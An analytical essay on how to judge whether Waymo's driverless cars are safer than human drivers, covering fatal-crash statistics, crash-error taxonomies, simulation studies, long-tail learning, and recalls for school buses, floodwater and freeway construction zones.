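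The third crash happened in Dallas on the night of August 7, 2026. CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* reports that, according to a preliminary police account, a man entered the road, an SUV hit him, and he fell into the opposite lane, where the Waymo hit him. Waymo says the man struck the left rear of its car, which had detected him and slowed to about 5 miles per hour. The crash counts as fatal either way, but the difference matters for fault, since a car that ran into a fallen man might have had time to stop. Police were still investigating when the article was published.

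Press reports and early police statements are weaker evidence about fault than a finished investigation. A car can also contribute to a crash without being legally at fault. In Denver on August 27, 2026, a driver hit a stopped vehicle and pushed it into a stopped Waymo. The two drivers said the Waymo had stopped suddenly for no apparent reason, while the company said it was yielding to a pedestrian. Police cited the rear driver for following too closely. If driverless cars stop unexpectedly more often than human drivers do, they could be in more rear-end crashes without ever being legally at fault.

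Waymo's injury figures give some reason to watch for this. Its cars had 96 percent fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections than the human benchmark, but only 48 percent fewer rear-end injury crashes, which make up nearly half of the fleet's remaining injury crashes. The accounts of the two rear-end deaths don't suggest that odd braking caused either one, and in San Francisco the Waymo car was in a queue.

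### Matching the crashes to the miles

Dividing the two earlier crashes by 271.3 million miles gives a rate of about 0.7 per 100 million miles. The 95 percent confidence interval is 0.09 to 2.7, so the upper limit is thirty times the lower one. This excludes the Dallas crash, which happened after June and outside the five areas in Waymo's mileage. Including it would raise the rate to 1.1, with an interval of roughly 0.2 to 3.2.

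Counting serious injuries and deaths together doesn't make up for the small number of fatal crashes. The cars had only about three crashes in the combined category in that period, so the two fatal ones are probably most of them. A 95 percent reduction in the combined category therefore doesn't mean 95 percent fewer deaths.

The fleet's 0.7 also can't be compared directly with the national 1.10, because the national figure counts people killed and Waymo's counts vehicles in fatal crashes. The country had 36,297 fatal crashes in 2024, or 1.10 per 100 million miles. If they involved 1.8 vehicles on average, as Waymo says police-reported crashes in general do, the rate would be about 2.0 vehicles per 100 million miles. The true national rate is probably between 1.1 and 2.0, since crashes that kill pedestrians or in which a car runs off the road often involve only one vehicle.

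Over Waymo's distance, human drivers would have had 3.0 vehicles in fatal crashes at the lower of those two rates and 5.4 at the higher. A fleet as safe as human drivers would have two or fewer about 43 percent of the time at the lower rate and about 10 percent at the higher. Waymo's count is lower than expected in both cases, but chance could explain the difference.

National rates also include rural roads and freeways, but the fleet should be compared with human drivers on the same city streets. Waymo says it has published benchmarks for involvement in fatal crashes, but its public comparison gives no figure for them. With two fatal crashes, the fleet would be clearly better than human drivers if the local human rate were above 2.3 vehicles in fatal crashes per 100 million miles. At the benchmark rate for serious injuries and deaths together, about 58 human-driven vehicles would have been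 in such crashes over the fleet's distance. The fleet's lead would already be statistically significant if more than about 11 percent of those vehicles were in fatal crashes.

Counting only fatal crashes that were the fleet's fault doesn't settle the comparison either. There seem to be none, which by the no-death rule would put Waymo's at-fault rate below 1.1 per 100 million miles. But the human benchmark would then have to exclude drivers who weren't at fault, which would lower it too.

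Kalra and Paddock recommended simulation and other tests to supplement road miles. Waymo has reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated its software in place of the drivers. It says the software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started the conflict, and 82 percent when it replaced the other driver. This is decent evidence that the software would prevent many of the deaths that people cause, although Waymo ran the study itself. The method can't reveal deaths that the software would cause in situations where human drivers are safe, because those situations don't appear among human crashes.

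### New software during the count

The statistics above assume that the fleet has one underlying death rate, but developers keep changing the software. Jang, who writes about how insurers should price driverless cars, treats each release as an abrupt change in the insured risk. Even for ordinary crashes, there is little data on any one version in one city. Using 648 Waymo crashes, Jang found that an estimate of a city's crash rate should give only 12 to 46 percent of the weight to the city's own record and the rest to the wider fleet's. Nearly every combination of city and software version has no deaths to count.

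A pooled death rate is an average over versions, weighted by miles, so the good record of earlier versions can hide a dangerous new one. Suppose that earlier versions drove 250 million miles at 0.3 deaths per 100 million, and that a new one has driven 20 million at 3 per 100 million. The expected total is 0.75 + 0.6 = 1.35 deaths, or 0.5 per 100 million miles, which is well below the national average. The new version's rate is nearly three times that average, but there would be a 55 percent chance that it had killed nobody so far.

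Waymo argues for pooling miles across software versions because splitting them weakens the statistics and because safety researchers routinely group different products, as in studies of automatic emergency braking from several manufacturers. It also says that recent miles make up most of the total and that it tests each release before using it. These are good reasons to publish a pooled rate, but judging a version on its own record would require about 272 million miles without a death, or about a year and a half of driving at the fleet's pace in early 2026.

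Updates usually aim to make the cars safer, so the pooled rate may well overstate the death rate of the current software. The Los Angeles Times reports that Waymo's crashes of all kinds fell from about 57 per million miles in 2023 to fewer than six in 2026. Waymo's advantage over human drivers in injury crashes hardly changed over those years, so much of the fall probably reflects fewer minor contacts or changes in how companies report them. Deaths may not have fallen as steeply. Some updates also don't work as intended, as the construction-zone corrections showed.

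### One fault in every car

The no-death rule also assumes that deaths are independent. This is roughly true of human drivers, because one person's mistake rarely makes a stranger across town more likely to make the same one. Cars with the same software can fail together, as the three Waymos did in the Route 101 closure, though no one was hurt. Kalra and Paddock mention cyberattacks as a possible new source of serious crashes, but their formulas don't include them. An attack on a whole fleet would be an extreme case of cars failing together.

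Suppose a hypothetical fleet drives 200 million miles a year and has 0.2 deaths per 100 million miles from independent crashes, or 0.4 a year. Once a decade, on average, a shared fault also kills 30 people before anyone can stop the cars, which adds three deaths a year to the long-run average. The true rate is then 3.4 deaths a year, or 1.7 per 100 million miles, well above the national rate for human drivers. Yet the fleet has about a 60 percent chance of going five years without such a disaster. It would then have driven a billion miles with about two deaths, and anyone applying the usual formula would conclude that it was much safer than human drivers.

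Driving more miles per year wouldn't correct this error, because the strength of the evidence depends on the number of separate occasions on which a shared fault could have appeared. If that number depends on time rather than miles, the no-death rule applies to years, and ruling out a once-a-decade disaster with 95 percent confidence takes about 30 years without one. Doubling the fleet would double the miles but wouldn't shorten the 30 years, and it could double the number of people at risk when the fault appeared.

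Smaller shared failures can also distort the count. The Machine Record's *A four-vehicle crash involving two Waymo robotaxis stopped at an intersection* (2026) describes a crash in Phoenix on November 16 in which an oncoming vehicle hit a stopped Waymo and pushed it into another. The oncoming driver was in critical condition. If such a crash is fatal, it adds two vehicles to the fleet's count, even if neither Waymo's software failed. As driverless cars become more common, crashes will more often involve several of them, and an interval that treats each vehicle as a separate event will be too narrow.

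The 30 deaths in the example are invented. So large a disaster is less likely because cars reach a given hazard at different times, most software mistakes hurt nobody, and an operator can withdraw the whole fleet after the first serious crash, as Waymo withdrew its cars from freeways. The number of people a shared fault could kill therefore depends heavily on how quickly the company notices it. Even when nobody gets hurt, incidents in which several cars make the same mistake are probably better evidence about this danger than another hundred million uneventful miles.

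## Which human crashes come from lapses and which from hard judgements

Supporters of narrow systems often assume that most crashes come from lapses, such as drinking, looking at a phone or taking a bend too fast. If so, software could match human drivers' injury record mainly by monitoring the road continuously and keeping to a sensible speed. But if most injuries come from scenes that are hard to interpret, the software would need more of the understanding that human drivers have.

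### How researchers sorted human errors

Driver error is the final failure in the chain of events behind 94 percent of crashes. That figure doesn't help much here, because it doesn't distinguish a driver who fell asleep from one who misread another driver's intentions. Mueller, Cicchino and Zuby of IIHS separated the errors into five kinds in *What humanlike errors do autonomous vehicles need to avoid to maximize safety?* (2020), using a federal survey of 5,471 police-reported crashes from 2005 to 2007. In each crash, somebody called an ambulance and at least one vehicle needed towing.

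Many crashes have several causes. *Challenging common assumptions around autonomous vehicles to maximize safety* (Mueller, 2022) describes a 1993 Toyota Camry that slid on standing water on a downhill bend, crossed the opposite lane and hit a utility pole. The investigators gave worn tyres as the immediate reason, since the rear pair had no tread left, but also listed the wet road and driving too fast for the conditions. The researchers therefore looked at all the driver-related factors in each crash, so the same crash can appear in more than one of the last three rows below.

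| Kind of error | Examples | Share of crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing and perceiving only | Distraction, a blocked view, noticing a hazard too late | 23% |
| Incapacitation | Alcohol, drugs, illness, sleep | 10% |
| Planning and deciding | Speeding, illegal manoeuvres, following too closely | 41% |
| Execution and performance | Poor evasive action, overcorrection | 23% |
| Predicting | Misjudging a gap or another car's speed, wrongly assuming what someone will do | 17% |

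The last three rows add up to 81 percent, but because of this overlap they cover only 61 percent of crashes, according to IIHS's *Human error and self-driving cars* (2020). Another 4 percent had unknown causes, and 2 percent came from vehicle failures.

The researchers then imagined that every vehicle on the road drove itself, saw better than people and was never incapacitated, but took the same risks as human drivers. Such vehicles would avoid the crashes in the first two rows, or 33 percent of the total, and the other 67 percent could remain. The estimate of a third applies only if developers copy human choices about speed and risk.

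IIHS's *Self-driving vehicles could struggle to eliminate most crashes* (2020) explains that to prevent the rest, developers would have to put safety ahead of speed and convenience. Cars would have to obey traffic laws, adapt to road conditions and allow for uncertainty about other people, for example by driving more slowly than a person would where there are many pedestrians. IIHS points to the Uber test vehicle that killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in 2018. Its software had trouble identifying her at the roadside, which better sensing would have dealt with, but it also failed to predict that she would cross and then failed to take the right evasive action.

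### Safety before speed

Partners for Automated Vehicle Education (PAVE), a coalition of self-driving companies and advocacy groups, replied on the day IIHS published the results. PAVE (2020) argued that developers can program cars never to speed or break traffic laws, and that the study blamed those behaviours for 38 percent of crashes. Adding this to the 34 percent that IIHS already considered preventable in the study's first version gave 72 percent. Claims Journal's *Autonomous Vehicle Firms Dispute Insurance Study’s Low Estimate of Crash Prevention* (2020) reports that the industry also said its cars were designed to avoid more complex errors, such as inadequate evasive manoeuvres.

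PAVE is right that speeding is mostly a choice. A car doesn't need to understand people to obey a speed limit, so a narrow system could still prevent a large share of the crashes that IIHS left in the "could remain" group. But the 72 percent estimate for those two changes is probably too high. It adds the 23 percent of crashes that involved speeding to the 15 percent that involved illegal manoeuvres, and some crashes may have involved both. Some of the speeding crashes might also have happened at a legal speed. And a driver can be below the posted limit but still too fast for the conditions, as on a flooded bend, where an automated car would slow down only if its software recognised the water.

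The reply also depends on what developers do. According to Automotive Fleet's *Industry Group Disputes IIHS Study on Life-Saving Potential of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), PAVE said that no developer had hinted at letting riders trade safety for speed. Six years later, NHTSA is examining reports that Tesla's driverless cars were speeding near schools.

The predicting errors, which appear in 17 percent of the crashes, are the best candidates for hard judgements. Some of them are still measurement problems, such as misjudging a gap or the speed of an oncoming car, which radar and lidar are well suited to prevent. Wrong assumptions about what another person will do are closer to Pratt's example of the mother and the teenagers at a red light. The published summaries don't give the number of crashes within the 17 percent that involved such assumptions.

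Suppose all of them were, and injuries divide the same way as crashes. By the earlier parity arithmetic, a system with a tenth of the human injury rate in all other crashes could have about five times the human rate in these and still match the overall human record. On these figures, the case that a narrow system can reach parity looks fairly strong.

The survey probably understates the importance of lapses. It covers only crashes between 6 a.m. and midnight, so it misses the hours when drivers are most likely to be drunk or asleep, and it dates from before most drivers carried smartphones. But it also leaves out the situations that people handle easily because they understand them, since it includes only crashes that people had, and this favours the narrow view. For example, human drivers seldom crash because they mistook a row of cones for a lane, but software might.

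In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety and Deployment*, Shetty, Tavafoghi and colleagues accept that driverless cars will probably eliminate the many crashes caused by impaired, distracted or reckless drivers. They are unsure whether the cars can avoid many of the remaining crashes, for which no driver is directly responsible. The crash record of a working fleet is better evidence on this than a survey of human errors.

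### Waymo's injury crashes by type

Waymo sorts its injury crashes by what collided with what, and compares the number in each group with the number human drivers would have had over the same 271.3 million miles driven through June 2026.

| Crash type | Human benchmark | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% fewer |
| Front-to-rear | 169 | 88 | 48% fewer |
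| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% fewer |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% fewer |
| Vehicles side by side (lateral) | 68 | 12 | 82% fewer |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% fewer |
| Secondary crash | 55 | 23 | 59% fewer |
| Motorcycle | 43 | 8 | 82% fewer |
| All others | 20 | 3 | 85% fewer |

Single-vehicle crashes give the clearest evidence about lapses. When a car runs off the road or hits a pole, the driver usually had nobody else's behaviour to interpret, and speed, drink and sleep are common causes. Waymo's cars had two such crashes with injuries, where human drivers would have had 72, and none in which an airbag went off, where human drivers would have had 54. A system that never drinks, dozes or speeds should produce roughly this result, whether or not it understands people.

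Intersection crashes account for nearly half of the difference between Waymo and human drivers, and lapses explain them less completely. A collision between two cars at an intersection usually begins when one driver runs a light, fails to yield or misjudges a gap. If Waymo's cars never did any of these things but were otherwise as exposed as everyone else, they would still be in the crashes that other drivers started, about half of the 404, or 202. They were in 15, so they must have avoided at least 187 crashes of the kind that other drivers start, unless their routes kept them away from the most dangerous turns.

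The same reasoning applies to all injury crashes, which involve about 1.8 vehicles each in the United States. If one driver starts each crash, those drivers make up about 55 percent of all drivers involved. A fleet that never started a crash, but got caught up in other people's as often as anyone else, would have about 55 percent fewer injury crashes than average. Waymo has 82 percent fewer, so its cars must avoid at least 60 percent of the crashes that other road users would have started with them, which sobriety alone would not achieve.

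Avoiding these crashes may not take deep understanding, though. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* reports that when a driverless car and another vehicle crashed while crossing on straight paths, the driverless car was already stationary 20 percent of the time, compared with 0.4 percent for human-driven vehicles in the same kind of crash. In sideswipes between vehicles going the same way, it was stationary 65 percent of the time, compared with 6 percent. The driverless cars may have stopped early as a precaution, which would also prevent many collisions, or they may have stopped in the wrong place, as the Cruise car did in the middle of an intersection in 2022.

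Pedestrian crashes are harder to interpret. The fall from 93 to 7 might mean that the software predicts what pedestrians will do, or that the cars drive slowly, see in every direction and brake promptly, which doesn't require knowing why a child is running. Outcome counts can't distinguish between these explanations or show how much either depends on remote staff.

The results for cyclists show how unreliable estimates for the smaller groups can be. Teoh and colleagues counted three Waymo crashes with cyclists through 2024, which put the rate 19 percent above the human rate, with a confidence interval from 62 percent below it to 269 percent above. Waymo's later and larger count of injury crashes puts the cyclist rate 86 percent below the human rate. This is much better evidence, but it comes from the company.

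The pattern therefore rules out the most pessimistic reading of the 2020 study, in which driverless cars avoid only the crashes that come from poor perception or incapacity. Driving on these city streets may still require hard judgements, but Waymo's system handled any it faced well enough to injure far fewer people than human drivers do.

### Striking another car and being struck

Front-to-rear crashes are the main exception to Waymo's large reductions. The 48 percent figure combines crashes where the Waymo hit the vehicle ahead with crashes where the vehicle behind hit the Waymo. The two types have very different implications for how well the software drives.

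Teoh and colleagues separated two-vehicle rear-end crashes by which vehicle struck the other. Waymo's cars hit the vehicle ahead twice in about 50 million miles, while human drivers would have done so about 22 times, a difference of 91 percent (confidence interval 63 to 98 percent). Other vehicles hit a Waymo from behind 13 times, 40 percent below the human rate, but the interval runs from 65 percent below to 3 percent above, so chance could account for the whole difference.

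A machine that never looks away has an advantage in keeping a safe distance from the car ahead, but it can do little to avoid being hit from behind. Every two-vehicle front-to-rear crash has one striking and one struck vehicle, so human drivers' 169 front-to-rear injury crashes should divide into about 85 in which they hit the car ahead and 85 in which they were hit from behind. Waymo's cars had 88 such crashes. If they were hit from behind in all 88, that would be close to the human figure of 85. Waymo's cars apparently almost never hit the car ahead, and are hit from behind about as often as human drivers.

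This explains the 48 percent without any failure of judgement by the software. But a car that sees well and brakes smoothly might be expected to get hit less often than average, because it would rarely have to stop in a hurry, and abrupt or puzzling stops could be cancelling out that advantage. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* found that driverless cars in rear-end crashes were stationary 52 percent of the time, compared with 65 percent for human-driven vehicles, so standing still unusually often does not seem to be the cause. These figures can't rule out abrupt braking, however, because a car hit while braking sharply would still be moving.

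Teoh and colleagues relied on the operators' own descriptions to decide which vehicle struck the other, which is another possible source of error. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, a language model that read such descriptions identified the driverless car as the striking vehicle in only 7 of the 26 crashes where the recorded contact areas showed that it was. Human readers may make fewer such mistakes. The contact areas also support the main finding. In more serious rear-end crashes, driverless cars struck another vehicle about 0.12 times for every time they were struck, compared with a ratio of 1 for human drivers.

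Teoh and colleagues also judged who or what mainly contributed to each of the 64 driverless Waymo crashes they kept. They concluded that the Waymo was the main contributor in five, possibly in another five, and not in the other 54. For Cruise, they concluded that its vehicle was the main contributor in six of 41 crashes and possibly in another three.

### A model driver who is always attentive

Waymo built a computer model of a driver who is always sober and watching the road, because no large group of such people can be found to compare with its software. It calls the model NIEON, for "non-impaired, eyes on conflict". Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2026) tested the software against this model in *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*, using the fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, that Waymo had reconstructed for earlier simulations.

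There were 107 such crashes from 2008 to 2017. An outside engineering firm reconstructed 91 of them without knowing who would use the results or why. Scanlon and colleagues left out heavy vehicles, pedestrians and other road users that Waymo's software couldn't replace, as well as roads the cars didn't serve. That left 52 drivers who had started a conflict and 39 who had to respond to one. When Waymo's software replaced the 52, it avoided every crash without emergency braking or swerving.

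The comparison with the attentive driver covers 36 of the 39 responders. In the other three cases, another vehicle hit the car from behind and nothing would have helped. The model driver takes over from Waymo's software only when a collision becomes imminent. Its response time depends on how quickly the danger becomes apparent, and the researchers fitted that response time to recordings of people whose eyes were on the road. It then brakes, reaching a maximum deceleration of 8.3 metres per second squared in just under 0.3 seconds, and may also swerve.

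| Outcome in the 36 avoidable cases | Waymo's software | NIEON, after Waymo's earlier driving |
|---|---|---|
| No urgent action needed | 20 | 20 |
| Avoided by braking or swerving | 12 | 10 |
| Collision | 4 | 6 |

In the 16 cases that needed urgent action, Waymo's software reduced the risk of serious injury by 93 percent and the model driver by 84 percent. All six of the model driver's collisions involved somebody turning left across its path. Waymo's software did better in all six, mainly because it responded sooner. In three, the model driver had not reacted before the impact.

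The difference of two crashes is too small to prove that the software is better. If the two drivers were equally good, both of those crashes would favor Waymo by chance a quarter of the time. Waymo's staff also ran the study and built the model, and they first released the results in 2022, so the simulated software is old. Chandler is a suburb with a dry climate, and the simulations excluded roads with speed limits above 45 miles per hour.

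The last column of the table matters more for the dispute about general intelligence, because the model driver is little more than a response time and rules for braking and steering. Combined with Waymo's cautious driving up to the moment of danger, it avoided 30 of 36 fatal crashes. In 20 of them, ordinary measures such as keeping to the speed limit and slowing early were enough. This suggests that most of the deaths came from inattention, impairment or speed, and that the responding driver rarely needed to make a difficult judgement to avoid the crash.

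But the model relied partly on human judgements that a car on the road has to make without human help. For each type of conflict, Waymo's staff defined what a driver would first expect and what would count as a surprise. They also used written guidelines to mark when the evidence of danger began and when it was complete.

### Average drivers or careful ones

Teoh and colleagues defend the average of all drivers as a useful baseline but say that beating it doesn't make a fleet "safe". They distinguish how people drive on average from how well a person could drive, and consider both fair to measure.

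Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to write safety principles that aim for driverless vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", which is a higher standard than matching the average driver. The principles must also aim to make British roads safer than they would be without such vehicles.

Some critics think human drivers are too low a standard for comparison. Streetsblog's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* calls "safer than humans" better than nothing but still unacceptable, and notes that drivers die at ten times the rate of public transport passengers. That is a good argument for investing in trains and buses, but it doesn't establish how well a car should drive. In GHSA's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often*, Jonathan Adkins, who heads the association of state highway safety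 officials, makes the opposite complaint, that people have expected driverless cars to be flawless while quietly accepting the human record.

Nobody has measured the injury rate of careful drivers in the cities Waymo serves, but the 2020 study allows a rough guess. If careful drivers avoided the 72 percent of crashes that PAVE counted as preventable, their rate would be 28 percent of the average. Waymo's injury-crash rate is lower than that, at 18 percent of its human benchmark. However, the earlier adjustment for empty cars, applied to IIHS's data, put the fleet slightly higher, at about 34 percent of the human rate. Waymo's injury rate is clearly lower than the average driver's on the streets it serves, but it is uncertain whether it is lower than a careful driver's.

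The standard of a careful driver also covers conduct that hurts nobody. British law judges careless driving by what is expected of a competent and careful driver, and it applies that test to particular acts, so a person with an excellent record can still fail it by driving into a closed road. By this standard, the times Waymo's cars drove into construction zones count against the company even though they did not raise its injury rate.

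The attentive-driver model covers only part of this standard. The National Transportation Safety Board is investigating a crash in which a Waymo struck a nine-year-old in a school zone, causing minor injuries. The model could help show whether the car braked as promptly as an attentive person would, but not whether a careful driver would already have been going more slowly, because it starts from the speed Waymo's software set.

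Somebody also has to decide how good the model driver should be. Waymo uses the model as a pass mark when testing new software, and can make it stricter or more lenient by changing the model's response time. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) compares this to choosing a different percentile of human drivers. A regulator that adopted a standard like Britain's would need to set the level itself or check the company's choice.

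Hard judgements matter more under a stricter standard. If careful drivers avoided 72 percent of the average driver's crashes but none of those involving predicting errors, such errors would appear in 17 of the remaining 28 percentage points, or about 60 percent of careful drivers' crashes. A system with a tenth of the careful driver's rate in all other crashes could then have only about 1.6 times the careful driver's rate in crashes involving predicting errors and still match the careful driver overall. The equivalent limit when matching the average driver is about five times the average driver's rate. The true share is probably below 60 percent, since some predicting errors occurred in crashes that also involved speeding. The argument that safe driving takes real understanding of other people is still stronger when systems are held to the British standard than when they are compared with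 the average human record.

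## Whether unusual situations become rarer as fleets learn

A fleet that handles unusual situations badly will improve if engineers correct the software after its cars first meet each kind of situation, and that kind never causes trouble again. How quickly it improves depends on how many kinds there are and how rare each one is.

### A heavy tail of surprises

Philip Koopman made the pessimistic case in *The Heavy Tail Safety Ceiling* (2018). Developers tend to drive until something goes wrong, fix it and continue. Koopman argued that this works if a modest number of fairly common surprises cause most of the problems, but works badly if many rare ones cause a large share of them, a pattern statisticians call a heavy tail.

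In each of two hypothetical cities, a car meets a surprise about once every 100,000 miles. The first city has 100 kinds of surprise, each occurring once in 10 million miles. After 100 million miles, the fleet has almost certainly met them all, and the expected rate of new kinds is only about one in 2 billion miles. The second city has a million kinds, each occurring once in 100 billion miles. After 100 million miles, engineers there have fixed about a thousand faults, but 99.9 percent of the kinds are still unseen, so the cars meet new ones nearly as often as at the start.

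Koopman concluded that driverless cars must cope with novelty and detect when a situation is unfamiliar, so that they can stay safe while uncertain. He did not conclude that safe driverless cars are impossible.

### How fast new kinds run out

Real roads presumably fall somewhere between the two cities. Let L₁, L₂ and so on be the number of times per mile that each kind of situation occurs. If encounters are independent, the chance that the fleet has driven N miles without meeting kind i is e^(−LᵢN). Multiplying each kind's rate by the chance that it is still unseen, and adding up the results, gives the expected rate at which the cars meet never-seen kinds:

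U(N) = L₁e^(−L₁N) + L₂e^(−L₂N) + L₃e^(−L₃N) + …

A common kind of situation adds almost nothing to this sum because the fleet will already have met it, while a kind that occurs much less often than once in N miles adds nearly its full rate.

To go further, we need an assumption about how quickly the rates fall off. Suppose the kinds are ranked from most to least common and the rate of the kind at rank i is C/iᵃ, where C is a constant. With a = 2, for example, the tenth most common kind is 100 times rarer than the most common one. The fleet has probably met every kind that occurs more often than once in N miles, which means those ranked above roughly (CN)^(1/a). Adding up the rates of all the rarer kinds gives a total proportional to

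N^−(1 − 1/a)

The exponent a has to be greater than 1, or the total rate of surprises would be infinite. The closer it is to 1, the heavier the tail and the less the fleet gains from more driving.

| a | Fall in the rate of never-seen kinds after ten times the miles | Extra driving needed for a tenfold fall |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.6-fold | 32 times the miles |
| 2 | 3.2-fold | 100 times |
| 1.5 | 2.2-fold | 1,000 times |
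| 1.2 | 1.5-fold | 1 million times |

Waymo's 271.3 million rider-only miles are about 38 times the 7.1 million in its early safety study. Between those totals, the rate of encountering new kinds of situations fell by about five-sixths if a is 2, but by less than half if a is 1.2.

Nobody has published a value of a for any city's roads, but an operator could estimate U(N) without one. The statistician I. J. Good published the method in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing. The expected number of kinds that the fleet has met exactly once is N × U(N), so the operator can count those kinds and divide by the miles. If the logs of 100 million miles contained 50 kinds of situation that came up once each, the cars would be meeting a new kind about every 2 million miles. The estimate depends on how finely the engineers sort situations, since they could treat all construction zones as one kind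 or every unusual layout as its own.

The calculation assumes that one encounter is enough to fix each kind of situation for good, but the result does not depend heavily on this. If only one encounter in five led to a lasting fix, the fleet would need five times the miles to reach the same point. With a = 2, it would meet unfixed kinds about 2.2 times as often at any given mileage, but that rate would still fall 3.2-fold with every tenfold increase in miles.

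Other departures from the assumption matter more. If no correction works for some kinds of situation, the failure rate stops falling when only those are left. A software update can make the cars fail in situations they used to handle, and a move to a new type of road exposes them to situations the fleet has had no chance to learn. But one correction may work for many kinds at once, and software that generalises well can handle some situations the first time they occur. The formula leaves out these last two possibilities, and anyone who expects narrow systems to handle the long tail of rare situations is relying on them.

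### Evidence of steady gains

Andrej Karpathy's "march of nines", in which each further nine takes the same amount of work, is more optimistic than the table. He roughly estimated that Tesla's system went through two or three nines in about five years. If miles alone produced the improvement and a were 2, each nine would take a hundred times as much driving as the one before. The work per nine could stay constant only if each year's work achieved far more than the last, through a bigger fleet, better simulation or software that generalises further. All three have been happening to some extent. Karpathy was describing his experience, though, and offered no measurement.

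Waymo has published better evidence that the software improves predictably. In *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (2025), Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues trained models of different sizes on 500,000 hours of driving to predict what other road users would do and plan the car's own path. Prediction error fell as a power law of the amount of computation used in training, as it does in language models. The larger models also did better in closed-loop tests, where the model's own choices affect what happens next. These tests matter because a model can predict recorded traffic well and still drive badly.

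The team also found that, to make the best use of growing computing power, model size should increase 1.5 times as fast as the amount of data. If the computation needed is proportional to model size times the amount of data, a hundredfold increase in computing power would call for a model about 16 times as large but only about six times as much driving data. So a company can keep improving its software without collecting data as fast as the long-tail formula might suggest.

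The paper doesn't show that unusual situations are becoming rarer. Under a power law, each halving of the error takes the same multiple of computing power, so returns diminish. The error is also an average over mostly ordinary driving, so it could fall steadily as a model got better at predicting traffic at junctions, even if its handling of closed ramps hardly changed.

The fleet's falling crash rate per mile also points to improvement, even though crashes involving Waymo's cars in Los Angeles tripled last year as the company added vehicles, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways*. But Waymo's lead over human drivers in avoiding injury crashes has held steady, which might seem to show that the cars have stopped learning.

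A better explanation is that Waymo's software causes few of the remaining injury crashes. *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (Understanding AI, 2026) covers 78 Waymo crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag. In 48 of them another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind. In 12 a vehicle hit a stopped Waymo from some other direction, and in 12 more somebody crashed into a moving one. The other six fit none of these groups. The article relies on Waymo's own accounts, but these agree with the outside evidence on rear-end crashes. If other drivers cause nearly all the serious crashes, the injury rate is a poor measure of whether the software is learning to handle unusual situations.

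Some individual fixes seem to have lasted. Between 2022 and 2024, Waymo's cars had at least seven low-speed crashes into chains, gates and similar barriers that the software had trouble detecting, according to NBC Washington's *Waymo issues recall for 1,200 driverless vehicles over minor crashes*. Nobody was hurt. Waymo had updated every affected car by the end of 2024. It has issued more recalls since the one for this fault, but they were for other problems.

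### School buses

School buses are a fair test of the one-encounter assumption because they are common and the rule is clear. Every American state requires drivers to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out.

Waymo's own recall report, published by the federal regulator NHTSA as *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), traces the problem to a software release dated August 20, 2025. The software already had a feature to keep the cars from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. The new release changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions. As a result, the software could treat a car that had correctly stopped for a school bus as blocking the bus, and make the car drive on.

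An update therefore created this fault, in a situation that the fleet must have met many times before. Waymo's first known case was on September 22, and it had corrected all the affected cars by November 17. NHTSA estimated that the fleet drove about 2 million miles a week, so it covered roughly 16 million miles between those dates. Waymo linked the fault to 12 traffic citations and no collisions.

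The August release may not explain every case. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025) reports six cases in a count that Atlanta's schools began in May, before that release. The Austin school district documented 19 cases. In one, according to NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025), a student who had just crossed in front of the Waymo was still in the road. The district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the streets while children were getting on and off buses. Waymo refused, as CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025) reports, and by December 1 it had received its 20th citation in Austin, after the correction had reached the whole fleet.

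On January 12, 2026, another Waymo stopped for an Austin school bus and then passed it, this time after a remote worker gave it a wrong answer. Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) summarises the federal investigators' early findings. Six vehicles passed the bus and only one was a Waymo, so people evidently break this rule too.

NHTSA opened a new inquiry in November 2026, covering 2,895 vehicles, because most of the reported incidents had happened after the correction. The rate of incidents could still have fallen sharply, since the cars drove with the August fault for only about two months before the correction and then drove for nearly a year after the correction. Waymo says it has received no citations since March 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). If so, the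 company may have largely solved the problem, though it took several attempts. None of these reports describes an injury to a child at a bus stop.

### Flooded roads

On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo came to a flooded stretch of a 40-mile-per-hour road in San Antonio. It slowed down and drove into the water, and nobody was hurt.

According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected floodwater that might be impassable and carried on at reduced speed. The cars in the school-bus incidents had also noticed the bus and stopped for it. The case for narrow systems depends on software recognising unusual situations, but these incidents show that the software must also give what it recognises more weight than its reasons to keep moving.

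On the day of the incident, Waymo changed its cars' maps and weather limits to keep them away from faster roads that were likely to flood. In early May it was still working on a permanent remedy. Such restrictions can be good safety practice, but in the formula they lower the rate at which the cars encounter floods without improving the cars' ability to handle them. The restrictions apparently didn't prevent every encounter, because in May Waymo had to pause service in Georgia and Texas after its cars entered flooded streets.

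### Freeway construction zones

Construction zones are the hardest test so far because Waymo has corrected how its fleet handles them more than once. The dates below come from the recall reports, the regulator's statements and press coverage of both.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| April 11 and 19, 2026 | Six cars in Phoenix drive past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones |
| From April 20 | Waymo restricts freeway driving until it has improved the cars' response to closures |
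| May 18 | Seven cars in the Bay Area drive between cones into lanes under construction |
| May 19 | Waymo restricts freeway driving again |
| June 8 | Waymo decides to recall 3,871 vehicles |
| June 16 to 29 | New software reaches all the driverless cars |
| June 25 | Freeway driving begins to resume |
| October 1 to November 6 | Eight incidents in closed freeway lanes |
| November 9 | Three more |
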